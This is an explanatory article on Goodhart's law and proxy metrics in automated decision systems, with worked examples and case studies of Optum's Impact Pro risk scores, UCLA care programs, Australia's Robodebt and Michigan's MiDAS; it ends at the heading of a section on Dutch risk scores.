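# When proxy metrics diverge from real goals in deployed AI systems

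## Proxies, goals and Goodhart's law

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal they cannot easily measure. For example, a university that wants students who will thrive (the goal) may rank applicants by the grades it expects them to earn (the proxy). Proxies are far older than computers, but automated systems rely on them heavily because software can act only on recorded data. When a proxy and its goal diverge, the system continues to act on the proxy, and the people in charge may see good numbers while results on the goal get worse.

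The best-known cases come from different fields. Health systems have used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need, welfare agencies have used averaged income as evidence of debt, and police forces and courts have used arrests as a stand-in for crime. YouTube, social media feeds and chatbots have been optimized for clicks, viewing time or approval as stand-ins for what users value. Automated essay scoring, web search and Zillow's home-price estimates all produced numbers that outsiders could exploit. These systems range from large learned models to software that does little more than arithmetic.

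### Why systems use proxies

Often nobody can observe the goal. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives the example of hiring. An employer wants to know whether an applicant would succeed in the job, but success is subjective and hard to measure, so evaluators use past hiring decisions instead. The employer also never learns how rejected applicants would have done.

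In other cases the goal can be observed, but too late to inform decisions about the system. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) orders the effects of a predictive system from short-term, measurable outcomes to longer-term ones and finally to broad policy aims such as better health. An agency that must decide this year whether to keep its software can base that decision only on the short-term outcomes.

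Cost and convenience also influence the choice of proxy. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that decision makers mostly settle on a "target of convenience", one for which data already exist. They add that the goal itself is often vague or multiple. Admissions officers, for example, want scholarship, varied interests and contributions to campus life. A model needs one explicit target, and if that target is grade point average, the model will favor applicants who take easy classes.

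### Three uses of a proxy

The same proxy can do quite different jobs, and grade point average can illustrate all of them.

A proxy can serve as a label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. For example, a university might train a model on former students' records to predict grades from applications, then admit the new applicants with the highest predictions. The model reproduces whatever is in the label, good or bad. Coston describes an algorithm that St George's Medical School withdrew after it learned from earlier admissions decisions to screen out women and racial minorities.

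A proxy can also serve as an objective, the quantity that a system tries to maximize or minimize. For example, software trained to raise average grades by choosing each student's next course influences grades as well as predicting them, and it may well learn to choose easy courses. A good correlation between the proxy and the goal in past data does little to prevent this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the point formally: even if a proxy M and the value V that people actually want correlate positively in some reference set of situations, the policy with the highest expected M need not be the policy with the highest expected V. The correlation is an average over situations that have already occurred, whereas a maximizer selects for the situation with the largest M, which may be rare or new.

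Finally, a proxy can trigger a decision by rule. A college might send a warning letter to every student whose average falls below 2.0. Such a system involves no prediction or search. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe how agencies turn hand-written policies into this kind of software, with no obvious role for machine learning. They add that the software then cannot account for facts that don't fit its fields. One system, used to assess whether sick people qualified for a state-provided caregiver, had a field for foot problems. An assessor recorded that one person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

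Real systems often combine these uses. For example, a model may predict a label, and a rule may then act on everyone above a certain score. These uses differ most in optimization pressure, which is how strongly the system, or the people around it, select for high values of the proxy. An objective is always under this pressure, while a training label is under none until somebody acts on the model's predictions.

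### The origin of Goodhart's law

The idea that such pressure can ruin a measure is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who spent many years at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they began to set targets for the quantity of money. Money can be counted in several ways, and *Goodhart's law* (2018), in which Goodhart recalls the period, says each country tended to choose the measure that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 might explain some of that, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

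At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a regularity observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart says the line was a humorous aside based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is a more rigorous version of much the same idea. It holds that relationships estimated under one policy cannot be used to predict the results of another, because people change their behavior when the policy changes. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, considers Goodhart's version more pessimistic, because economists could address Lucas's critique by building people's likely reactions into the model.

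The American social scientist Donald Campbell arrived at a similar principle by evaluating public programs. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits Campbell with noticing the problem first and Goodhart with finding it independently. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. In one of Campbell's examples, a school experiment in Texarkana paid private contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the children the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching but lost that value once the scores became the purpose of the teaching.

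The best-known wording came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which examined the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording allows no exceptions, which makes it a stronger claim than the tendency Goodhart described.

### Four ways a proxy can fail under pressure

None of these formulations explains why the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) tried to identify the mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They reserve the term "Goodhart effect" for cases in which optimization itself causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their basic model, a decision maker called the regulator wants states of the world with a high goal value G but can see only a proxy value M, so it accepts only states in which M exceeds some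 threshold. They distinguish four types of failure, building on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

**Regressional Goodhart** occurs because selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. Height helps in basketball, but a coach who chose players by height alone would pick some tall players who weren't very good and pass over shorter ones who were better. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this type as the most basic and as unavoidable, because it occurs whenever the proxy is inexact.

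**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection reaches unusual values of the proxy, where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, grew to that height because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball. The failure can come from a model that was too simple and fitted only the ordinary range well enough, or from a real change in conditions. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand, so the same reading no longer implies the same damage.

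**Causal Goodhart** occurs when someone acts on a proxy that was correlated with the goal without causing it. Steele imagines a government that notices that births follow wedding ring sales by about a year, and restricts those sales to try to slow population growth. Couples would marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and the correlation would disappear. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a test for this type: the problem goes away if one selects existing cases in which the proxy is high instead of intervening to raise it. For example, a town that already has few ring sales probably does have fewer births. The crudest form is direct manipulation of the metric, as when a teacher who wants pupils to learn changes their grades.

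**Adversarial Goodhart** requires other people or systems with their own aims. If scouts select for height, aspiring professionals may lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the other party already had a conflicting aim from cases where the regulator creates one by offering a reward. They call the latter the cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras.

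The types often occur together, and researchers disagree about how to assign real cases to them.

### Selection on a noisy proxy, in numbers

The regressional type is simple enough to calculate. Suppose the goal G follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution across a large population, with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is M = G + noise, where the noise is independent of G and has the same distribution. The proxy's errors average out to zero, and its correlation with the goal is about 0.71.

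Suppose we select the top 1% by proxy. Variances of independent quantities add, so M has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The top 1% of any normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected group averages 2.67 × 1.41, or about 3.8, on the proxy. Goal and noise contribute equally to the variation in M, so the best estimate of G for any observed M is M/2. The selected group therefore averages about 1.9 on the goal, and noise accounts for the other half of its average proxy score.

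| Share selected by proxy | Average proxy | Average goal | Average goal if one could select on the goal itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Top 1% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.8 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

Harder selection widens the gap between proxy and goal, from about 1.2 points in the top row to 2.4 in the bottom row, yet the goal keeps rising. As *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes, when this is the only problem, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice. The mistake is to treat that value as an accurate measure of the goal. Someone who measured the selected 1% again, using a second proxy with independent errors, would find an average of about 1.9 and might wrongly conclude that the group had declined. The proxy also becomes less useful for telling members of that group apart, because its correlation with the goal drops to about 0.3 among them.

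*Photons = Tokens* (2026) shows that, in this model, the real share of any gain on the proxy equals the square of the correlation between proxy and goal. Here that is 0.71 squared, or one half. Selecting harder does not change the share, but a better proxy does. If the variance of the noise fell from 1 to 0.25, four fifths of the gain would be real, and the top 1% by proxy would average about 2.4 on the goal. *Photons = Tokens* calls the rest of the gain "pure gaming", which is an odd name because the model does not require anyone to game the proxy. The constant share is reassuring, but it depends on the bell curve. When errors are more prone to extreme values, strong selection can become useless or even harmful, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025).

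### Poor from the start, or spoiled by use

A proxy can be a bad measure before anyone optimizes for it, although people often cite Goodhart's law whenever a metric misleads. If a label differs systematically from the outcome that matters, a model trained on it inherits the difference from the start, a problem called label bias. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that training on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it at scale, and that this mechanism is harder to detect than other sources of algorithmic bias. Coston's work suggests that this is partly because developers usually test a model against the same kind of label they trained it on. A model can therefore test as highly accurate and still be invalid for its intended purpose.

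A proxy can also start out sound and get worse because people or systems act on it. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model this in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*. The training data are clean, but once people know that a model will be used to judge them, they go to some trouble to alter the information it uses about them. A check against historical data would not reveal the problem, because those data predate the changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that these mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimization does not always reduce performance on the goal.

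Developers can in principle find label bias before launch by comparing the label with a better measure of the goal, and can fix it by choosing a different label. A proxy's deterioration shows up only after launch, and a replacement may deteriorate too if the pressure on it stays the same. Regressional error falls between the two, because the noise is present from the start but does little damage until someone selects the highest-scoring options and trusts their scores.

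## Health-care cost as a stand-in for medical need

Many US hospitals run care management programs that give patients with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide which patients get a place. One of the largest such products is Impact Pro, sold by Optum, the health services arm of UnitedHealth Group. It ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost, which turned out to be a racially biased measure of how sick they were.

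The evidence comes from Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They worked with one large academic hospital to obtain data that outsiders rarely see: the software's inputs, its predictions, and the patients' later health and spending. They did not name the product, but Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identified it as Impact Pro.

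### How the hospital used Impact Pro

The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, which recorded age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. Its developers deliberately left out race. The software predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year, and the hospital used that prediction as a risk score.

The hospital automatically identified patients for enrollment in the program if their risk was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received background information from the patients' records and considered whether the program would help.

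Ideally the hospital would have ranked patients by how much the program would help them. That is a causal effect, the difference between what would happen to the same person with and without the program, and it is hard to estimate from past records. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Impact Pro added the assumption that future cost is a good measure of need.

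Cost was a conventional proxy for medical need. Sicker people generally need and receive more care, and insurers already record what that care costs. Some hospitals also had contracts that made them share the financial risk of expensive patients. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The industry estimates that such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

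### Equal scores, unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. They compared each patient's risk score with the patient's health in the year the score was meant to predict. Their main measure of health was the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, a difference associated with 7.6% higher mortality in clinical trials.

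Impact Pro was badly calibrated for health, but testing it only against cost would have revealed almost no problem. A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome in both. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059, so the score was well calibrated for cost.

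Both results can hold because care for Black patients cost less than care for equally ill White patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, it cost $1,801 less per year. The difference was still $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialist visits, and higher costs for emergency care and dialysis.

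The data do not show why Black patients receive less care, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on two likely explanations. Poorer patients, even those with insurance, may struggle to reach a clinic or take time away from work and children. Discrimination by doctors, or patients' distrust of the health system, may also reduce the care that Black patients receive. In one randomized trial, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

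### Why a better cost model would not have helped

Impact Pro is a case of label bias because its label, cost, differed systematically from health. As a hypothetical example, suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year in one group of patients and $1,600 in another. A model that predicts spending perfectly will give the same score, $8,000, to a patient with four conditions in the first group and a patient with five in the second. If the program admits patients who score $8,000 or more, those in the second group have to be sicker to get in.

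Improving the model's accuracy does not close this gap, since the model already predicts its label perfectly. More data would not help either. Random errors in a proxy tend to average out over many patients, but these errors all go in the same direction. Hiding race from the model also fails, because the difference in spending is in the label itself and the model can reproduce it from inputs such as past costs. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health". The same kind of error can affect criminal risk scores that treat arrests as a record of crime.

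The researchers ran a simulation to estimate the effect on selection. They swapped healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) reported that an unbiased algorithm would produce a share of 46.5%, which is probably too strong a reading of the figure. The simulation used patients' actual health during the year in question, which could not be known in advance. The result shows how large the disparity was, but a hospital that changed its label should expect a smaller shift.

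### Three labels compared

Obermeyer and colleagues got a more realistic estimate in the same paper by training three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. None of the models used race. The researchers trained them on a random two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest.

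The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's predictions. The middle columns give this group's share of the total for all patients.

| Label used in training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

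Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, and all three did reasonably well on the others. The racial makeup of the selected group varied much more than the models' performance. Switching from predicting total cost to predicting chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group, from 14.1% to 26.7%.

Patients selected for chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of total costs, compared with 16.5% for patients selected by the cost model. That drop of 4.4 percentage points is about a quarter of what the cost model captured, though Obermeyer and colleagues regard the models' performance as notably similar. The drop might matter to a hospital that only wanted to find its most expensive patients.

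Total cost was a questionable label even on financial grounds, because such a hospital would presumably care more about costs that a nurse or an extra appointment could prevent. Patients selected by total cost accounted for 18.7% of these avoidable costs, only slightly more than the 18.2% for patients selected for chronic conditions. The model trained on avoidable cost reached 21.5% and also selected a larger share of Black patients.

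### Optum's reply and the role of doctors

Optum thanked the researchers but, in a statement quoted in Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, called the conclusions and the hospital's use of the model "misleading". It said the cost model was only one of many pieces of information intended for selecting patients, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. Government Technology reported that UnitedHealth Group also said the research had confirmed the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do".

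The claim about accuracy is correct and consistent with the study's findings. In its reply, Optum holds the hospital responsible for the choice of patients. But Obermeyer and colleagues say the algorithm's stated goal is to predict complex health needs to target care, which makes it harder to separate the product from its use.

The hospital's enrollment records help show whether doctors made up for the score's defects. The program enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. If doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black. The difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test.

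Even among patients with similar cost scores, selecting those with the worst predicted health would have been a better choice and would have produced a group that was 26.9% Black. Ignoring the cost score and enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%.

These comparisons don't fully isolate the doctors' judgment, because enrollment also depended on factors such as where patients received primary care and whether they lived in a nursing home. Still, they provide little evidence that human review corrected the problem. It is also unclear whether doctors working without software would have done better. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that Ghani's team had found algorithms to be biased, but less so than people, in unpublished comparisons in health, criminal justice and education.

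### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, Optum, only after they had finished their analysis. Optum repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same risk scores.

The researchers and the company then began testing a fix together. They kept the patient sample, input variables and training process, but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Because cost still counted toward the score, the company could remove most of the measured bias without abandoning its original aim.

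The repair required no new machine learning technique. Obermeyer told Nature that rerunning an algorithm with another variable is easy, and that the hard part is deciding which variable to use. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect label. A condition enters the record only if a doctor diagnoses it, so people with poor access to care may look healthier than they are. If that affected Black patients more, the true disparity was larger than these counts suggest, both before and after the repair.

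It is unclear whether Optum ever put the new label into the product that hospitals use. In the 2019 paper, the researchers said they were working with the company, unpaid, with the goal of rolling out the label in a future version. The 84% figure therefore comes from a successful test on the company's data, with no confirmed effect on who receives care.

### Regulators respond

In response to the study, New York's financial services superintendent and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth Group's chief executive on October 25, 2019. They called on the company to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. It is unclear how the inquiry ended.

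A broader federal response came in May 2024, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law. Section 1557 bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. The rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that appears broad enough to include risk scores like Impact Pro's. Hospitals had until May 1, 2025 to comply with the requirements for these tools. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of the protected traits, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one (DLA Piper, 2024).

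This approach is poorly suited to label bias. According to an HHS letter on the rule, the duty to identify risk depends on a tool's inputs, whereas the problem with Impact Pro was its label. Impact Pro did not use race, so the duty would apply to it only because it used age and sex. A tool with an equally biased label but no such inputs could fall outside the duty, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply. La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025), in *The Future of Algorithmic Nondiscrimination Compliance in the Affordable Care Act*, call for audits of high-risk tools and more attention to discrimination through proxies.

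Enforcement has been uncertain from the start. The American College of Radiology warned before the 2025 deadline that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and was undergoing a major reorganization, which made the agency's intentions harder to judge. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity. The ruling did not affect the provision on decision tools, and HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the rest of the rule remained in force.

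A change to the rules under another civil rights law, Title VI, may matter more. In July 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations, which cover race discrimination in federally funded programs. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Impact Pro fits that description well, since the software did not use race and there is no evidence that its makers meant to disadvantage anyone. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, but only along with other evidence that discrimination was intentional.

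LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers, notes that the change applies only to Title VI, but the Milbank Memorial Fund lists Section 1557 among the later laws that followed Title VI's disparate-impact model. It is therefore unclear how HHS would treat a hospital whose software produced an unintended racial disparity.

HHS continued to use Section 1557 in 2026, but for other kinds of cases. In April it resolved two complaints about communication with deaf patients, and in September it announced findings against Duke University's medical school over its admissions. Yang (2026), in *FairCare Verification Offers a Human-Centered Path for AI in Medicaid*, points out that civil rights enforcement relies largely on individual complaints, whereas the harm from an algorithm may be visible only in population-wide statistics. This difficulty would remain under any administration. A Black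 patient just below Impact Pro's threshold would have had no way of knowing that a healthier White patient had scored above it.

### Need and likely benefit

The sickest patients are not necessarily the ones a care program helps most, although the hospital also assumes they are. Even a perfect measure of need would not test that assumption. For example, someone with advanced cancer may already see specialists every week and gain little from another nurse's calls. But a nurse who notices a lapsed prescription might keep someone with milder but poorly controlled diabetes out of the hospital.

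An earlier care program at UCLA Health, a hospital and clinic system in Los Angeles, used a model that predicted hospital admissions and emergency visits. This target is closer to the avoidable-cost label than to total cost. *Proactive Care Management of AI-Identified At-Risk Patients Decreases Preventable Admissions* (2024) reports that potentially preventable admissions fell by 27% (95% confidence interval 6% to 44%) among 3,007 high-risk patients as UCLA introduced the program to groups of clinics in stages. Preventable emergency visits showed no clear immediate drop.

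The results show no simple relationship between risk and benefit. Total hospital admissions fell by 5% among the patients at highest risk and by 23% in the next group down, while emergency visits fell by 24% in the highest-risk group and 12% in the next. All four estimates are imprecise enough to be compatible with no effect. A third group, with high predicted risk but few recent hospital or emergency visits, received less intensive help from clinic staff. Its admissions fell by 30% and its emergency visits by 42%, though the researchers had to analyze this group differently because its earlier visit rates were close to zero by definition.

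In December 2024 UCLA began using predicted cost to choose patients for a proactive care program from its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the federal insurance program mainly for older people. Using a cost label five years after the Impact Pro study may still be reasonable. According to UCLA's *Evaluation of MA Proactive Care Program Using Cost Prediction Model*, the program's goal is to reduce the use of care, and cost is a closer proxy for that than for medical need. The same disparity could still arise if some groups of patients receive less care than others who are equally sick.

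UCLA is testing the new method in a randomized trial. Each month the model identifies the 500 patients with the highest predicted costs. Staff contact a randomly chosen half of them, and the others wait ten months unless their provider asks for earlier enrollment. Because the split is random, later differences between the two halves should show what the program achieves for the patients the model selects. The trial cannot show whether using another label would identify people who benefit more, because it excludes patients with lower predicted costs.

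The trial has a planned enrollment of 5,000. BiotechHunter's *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients* lists its completion date as June 30, 2026. A copy of the registry entry that FindATrial reviewed earlier in June showed no results, and UCLA does not appear to have published any since.

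## Averaged income and risk flags as evidence of welfare debt and fraud

Welfare agencies that relied on poor proxies have billed people for money they did not owe or accused them of fraud. The largest case is the Australian government program known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Robodebt was an automated rule with no learned model, though some accounts call it an AI system. The software divided a person's yearly income into equal parts and compared the result with what the person had declared.

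Robodebt treated a discrepancy between two records as a debt. Michigan's unemployment agency treated mistakes as fraud. Dutch authorities used risk scores that put individuals under suspicion because of patterns in the groups they belonged to. Correcting one of these errors does not correct the others.

### How Robodebt turned a discrepancy into a debt

Australian law bases benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so someone who earns nothing in one fortnight gets help then. Recipients declared their income every fortnight, but employers often reported the same earnings to the tax office as a single sum for the whole financial year.

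The Department of Human Services had compared these records for years. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files each year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if questions remained, required the employer to provide more detailed pay information.

*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview of a report by a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. The overview describes how the department then replaced most of this work with software. The department now asked recipients to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or their explanation did not resolve it, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given and recalculated the benefit for each fortnight. Any apparent overpayment became a debt,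 and the department could add a 10% penalty.

Even an honest answer could lead to a false debt. The first letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and total earnings, and some did so because the total was correct. Nobody warned them that the department would then spread those earnings over fortnights when they had not worked.

Disproving a debt was difficult. The department went back as far as five years, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people respond online.

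### A false debt, step by step

Suppose a single person without children earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights from July to December 2016. The job ends, and the person spends the next 13 fortnights on Newstart, which was then Australia's main unemployment benefit, and correctly declares no earnings. Averaging the year's A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 per fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

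Under the Newstart income test for 2016–17, a recipient could earn A$104 a fortnight without losing anything. The benefit then fell by 50 cents for each dollar between A$104 and A$254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$1,000 would therefore reduce the benefit by:

0.5 × (254 − 104) + 0.6 × (1,000 − 254) = 75 + 447.60 = A$522.60

Over 13 fortnights the false debt is A$6,793.80, or A$7,473.18 with the penalty. The person owes nothing. (The calculation leaves out Working Credit, which let some recipients keep more of their earnings.)

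Deanna Amato worked full time for the first half of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit only for the second half. The department averaged her earnings over the whole year. She challenged the resulting debt in the Federal Court in 2019, and the government admitted that it was unlawful.

### Why averaging fails

In the example, averaging moves income from months when the person was not on benefits into months when they were, which would produce a false debt under almost any income test. Averaging can also fail for someone who receives benefits all year, because payments do not fall in a straight line as income rises. An article in The Conversation explains this with Jensen's inequality. When two incomes lie on either side of a bend in the line, the average of the payments due at those incomes differs from the payment due at the average income.

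The table applies the 2016–17 test to three people whose income alternates between two amounts. It uses the maximum single rate from September 2016 to March 2017, A$528.70 a fortnight.

| Income in alternate fortnights | Correct average payment | Payment calculated from average income | Apparent error per fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$500 and A$700 | A$246.10 | A$246.10 | None |
| A$0 and A$400 | A$447.40 | A$480.70 | A$33.30 underpaid |
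| A$0 and A$2,000 | A$264.35 | A$6.10 | A$258.25 overpaid |

The first person's income stays on a straight part of the income test, so averaging gives the right total. The second person's income crosses the points where the benefit starts to fall faster, so averaging makes it look as if the government owes them money. The third person's income crosses the point where the benefit reaches zero. Their payment cannot fall below zero in high-earning fortnights, but averaging moves the excess income into fortnights when they were entitled to the full rate.

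Averaging should therefore have produced some credits as well as debts. The Conversation article suggests the software may have ignored the credits, but it offers no direct evidence.

Averaging would have been harmless if recipients had steady incomes, but few did. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analyzed government data for the royal commission and described the results in an article for The Conversation. Among recipients with earnings, income was stable over the financial year for less than 3% of those on youth payments, about 5% of those on Newstart and 5–10% of those on parenting payments. More than 90% of those with variable incomes had periods when their income differed from their average by over A$100 a fortnight.

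### How many debts were wrong

The first article estimates that the department raised about 567,000 debts by averaging and that about 470,000 of them, or 83%, were false. The article calls this a false-positive rate, but that term means the share of people billed out of everyone the department checked who owed nothing, and these figures do not include that total.

The 83% figure is uncertain even as a share of debts. The 470,000 figure comes from the government's 2020 decision to refund debts it had calculated wholly or partly by averaging, as The Guardian's *Robodebt* (2020) reported. It refunded them because the method was unlawful, without first establishing what each person owed. Some people did owe money, since the later court settlement has a category for those whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount the government had recovered. The other 97,000 debts were not necessarily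 correct, because the government eventually reduced all debts based on averaging to zero.

Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### Warnings and consequences

The department had evidence of the problem before the full launch. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. The royal commission concluded that, at full scale, about 60% of reviews could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. By late January 2017, 76% of people in the online program had debts based on averaging.

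Managers also judged the program by a poor proxy. According to the same extracts, the department measured success by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved, and a false debt improved both numbers. Officials had promised that a package of measures would save A$1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings coming from this program. In late 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week. Reports to the minister described great success and left out staff concerns.

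Lawyers at another department had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. The government continued the program until November 2019, despite public criticism and repeated tribunal decisions against averaged debts.

The royal commission reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after receiving these debts. It also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, or NACC, which published its findings on March 11, 2026. The *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* says that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials who were preparing the 2015 proposal,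 and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the program in 2017. The NACC did not refer either of them to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offense beyond reasonable doubt.

On June 23, 2026, Beach approved a settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, in addition to the refunds and an earlier settlement of about A$112 million. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 people had registered. Many can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules the fixed payments for between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments for mid-2028.

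### Michigan: mistakes treated as fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency used a US$47 million computer system called MiDAS to find improper claims. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency used it to decide many fraud cases without human review. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week, and MiDAS could wrongly spread a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks. This error, known as income spreading, was much like Robodebt's. For example, a worker who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job would seem to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks on benefits.

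But a fraud finding also requires intent, and wage records contain no evidence of that. The same discrepancy can appear whether a person lied deliberately, misread a form, reported pay in the wrong week or was overpaid because of the agency's own mistake.

The state later reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The results appear in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

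| How the agency decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these percentages imply about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the cases. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported that an earlier review of 22,427 cases had overturned 93% of them.

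Cases that went to an investigator had a much lower error rate, but the review does not show how much of the difference was due to the investigators. The agency may have sent them cases with stronger evidence. The state still reversed nearly half of the findings in these cases, so human review was not enough to make the accusations reliable.

The news site Bridge Michigan wrote that the system had flagged 40,000 people whose claims were valid. But the state says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The state has an interest in that account, but if it is right, many of these people did owe money, though not a fraud penalty. The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and by August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

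### Dutch risk scores: group patterns as grounds for suspicion

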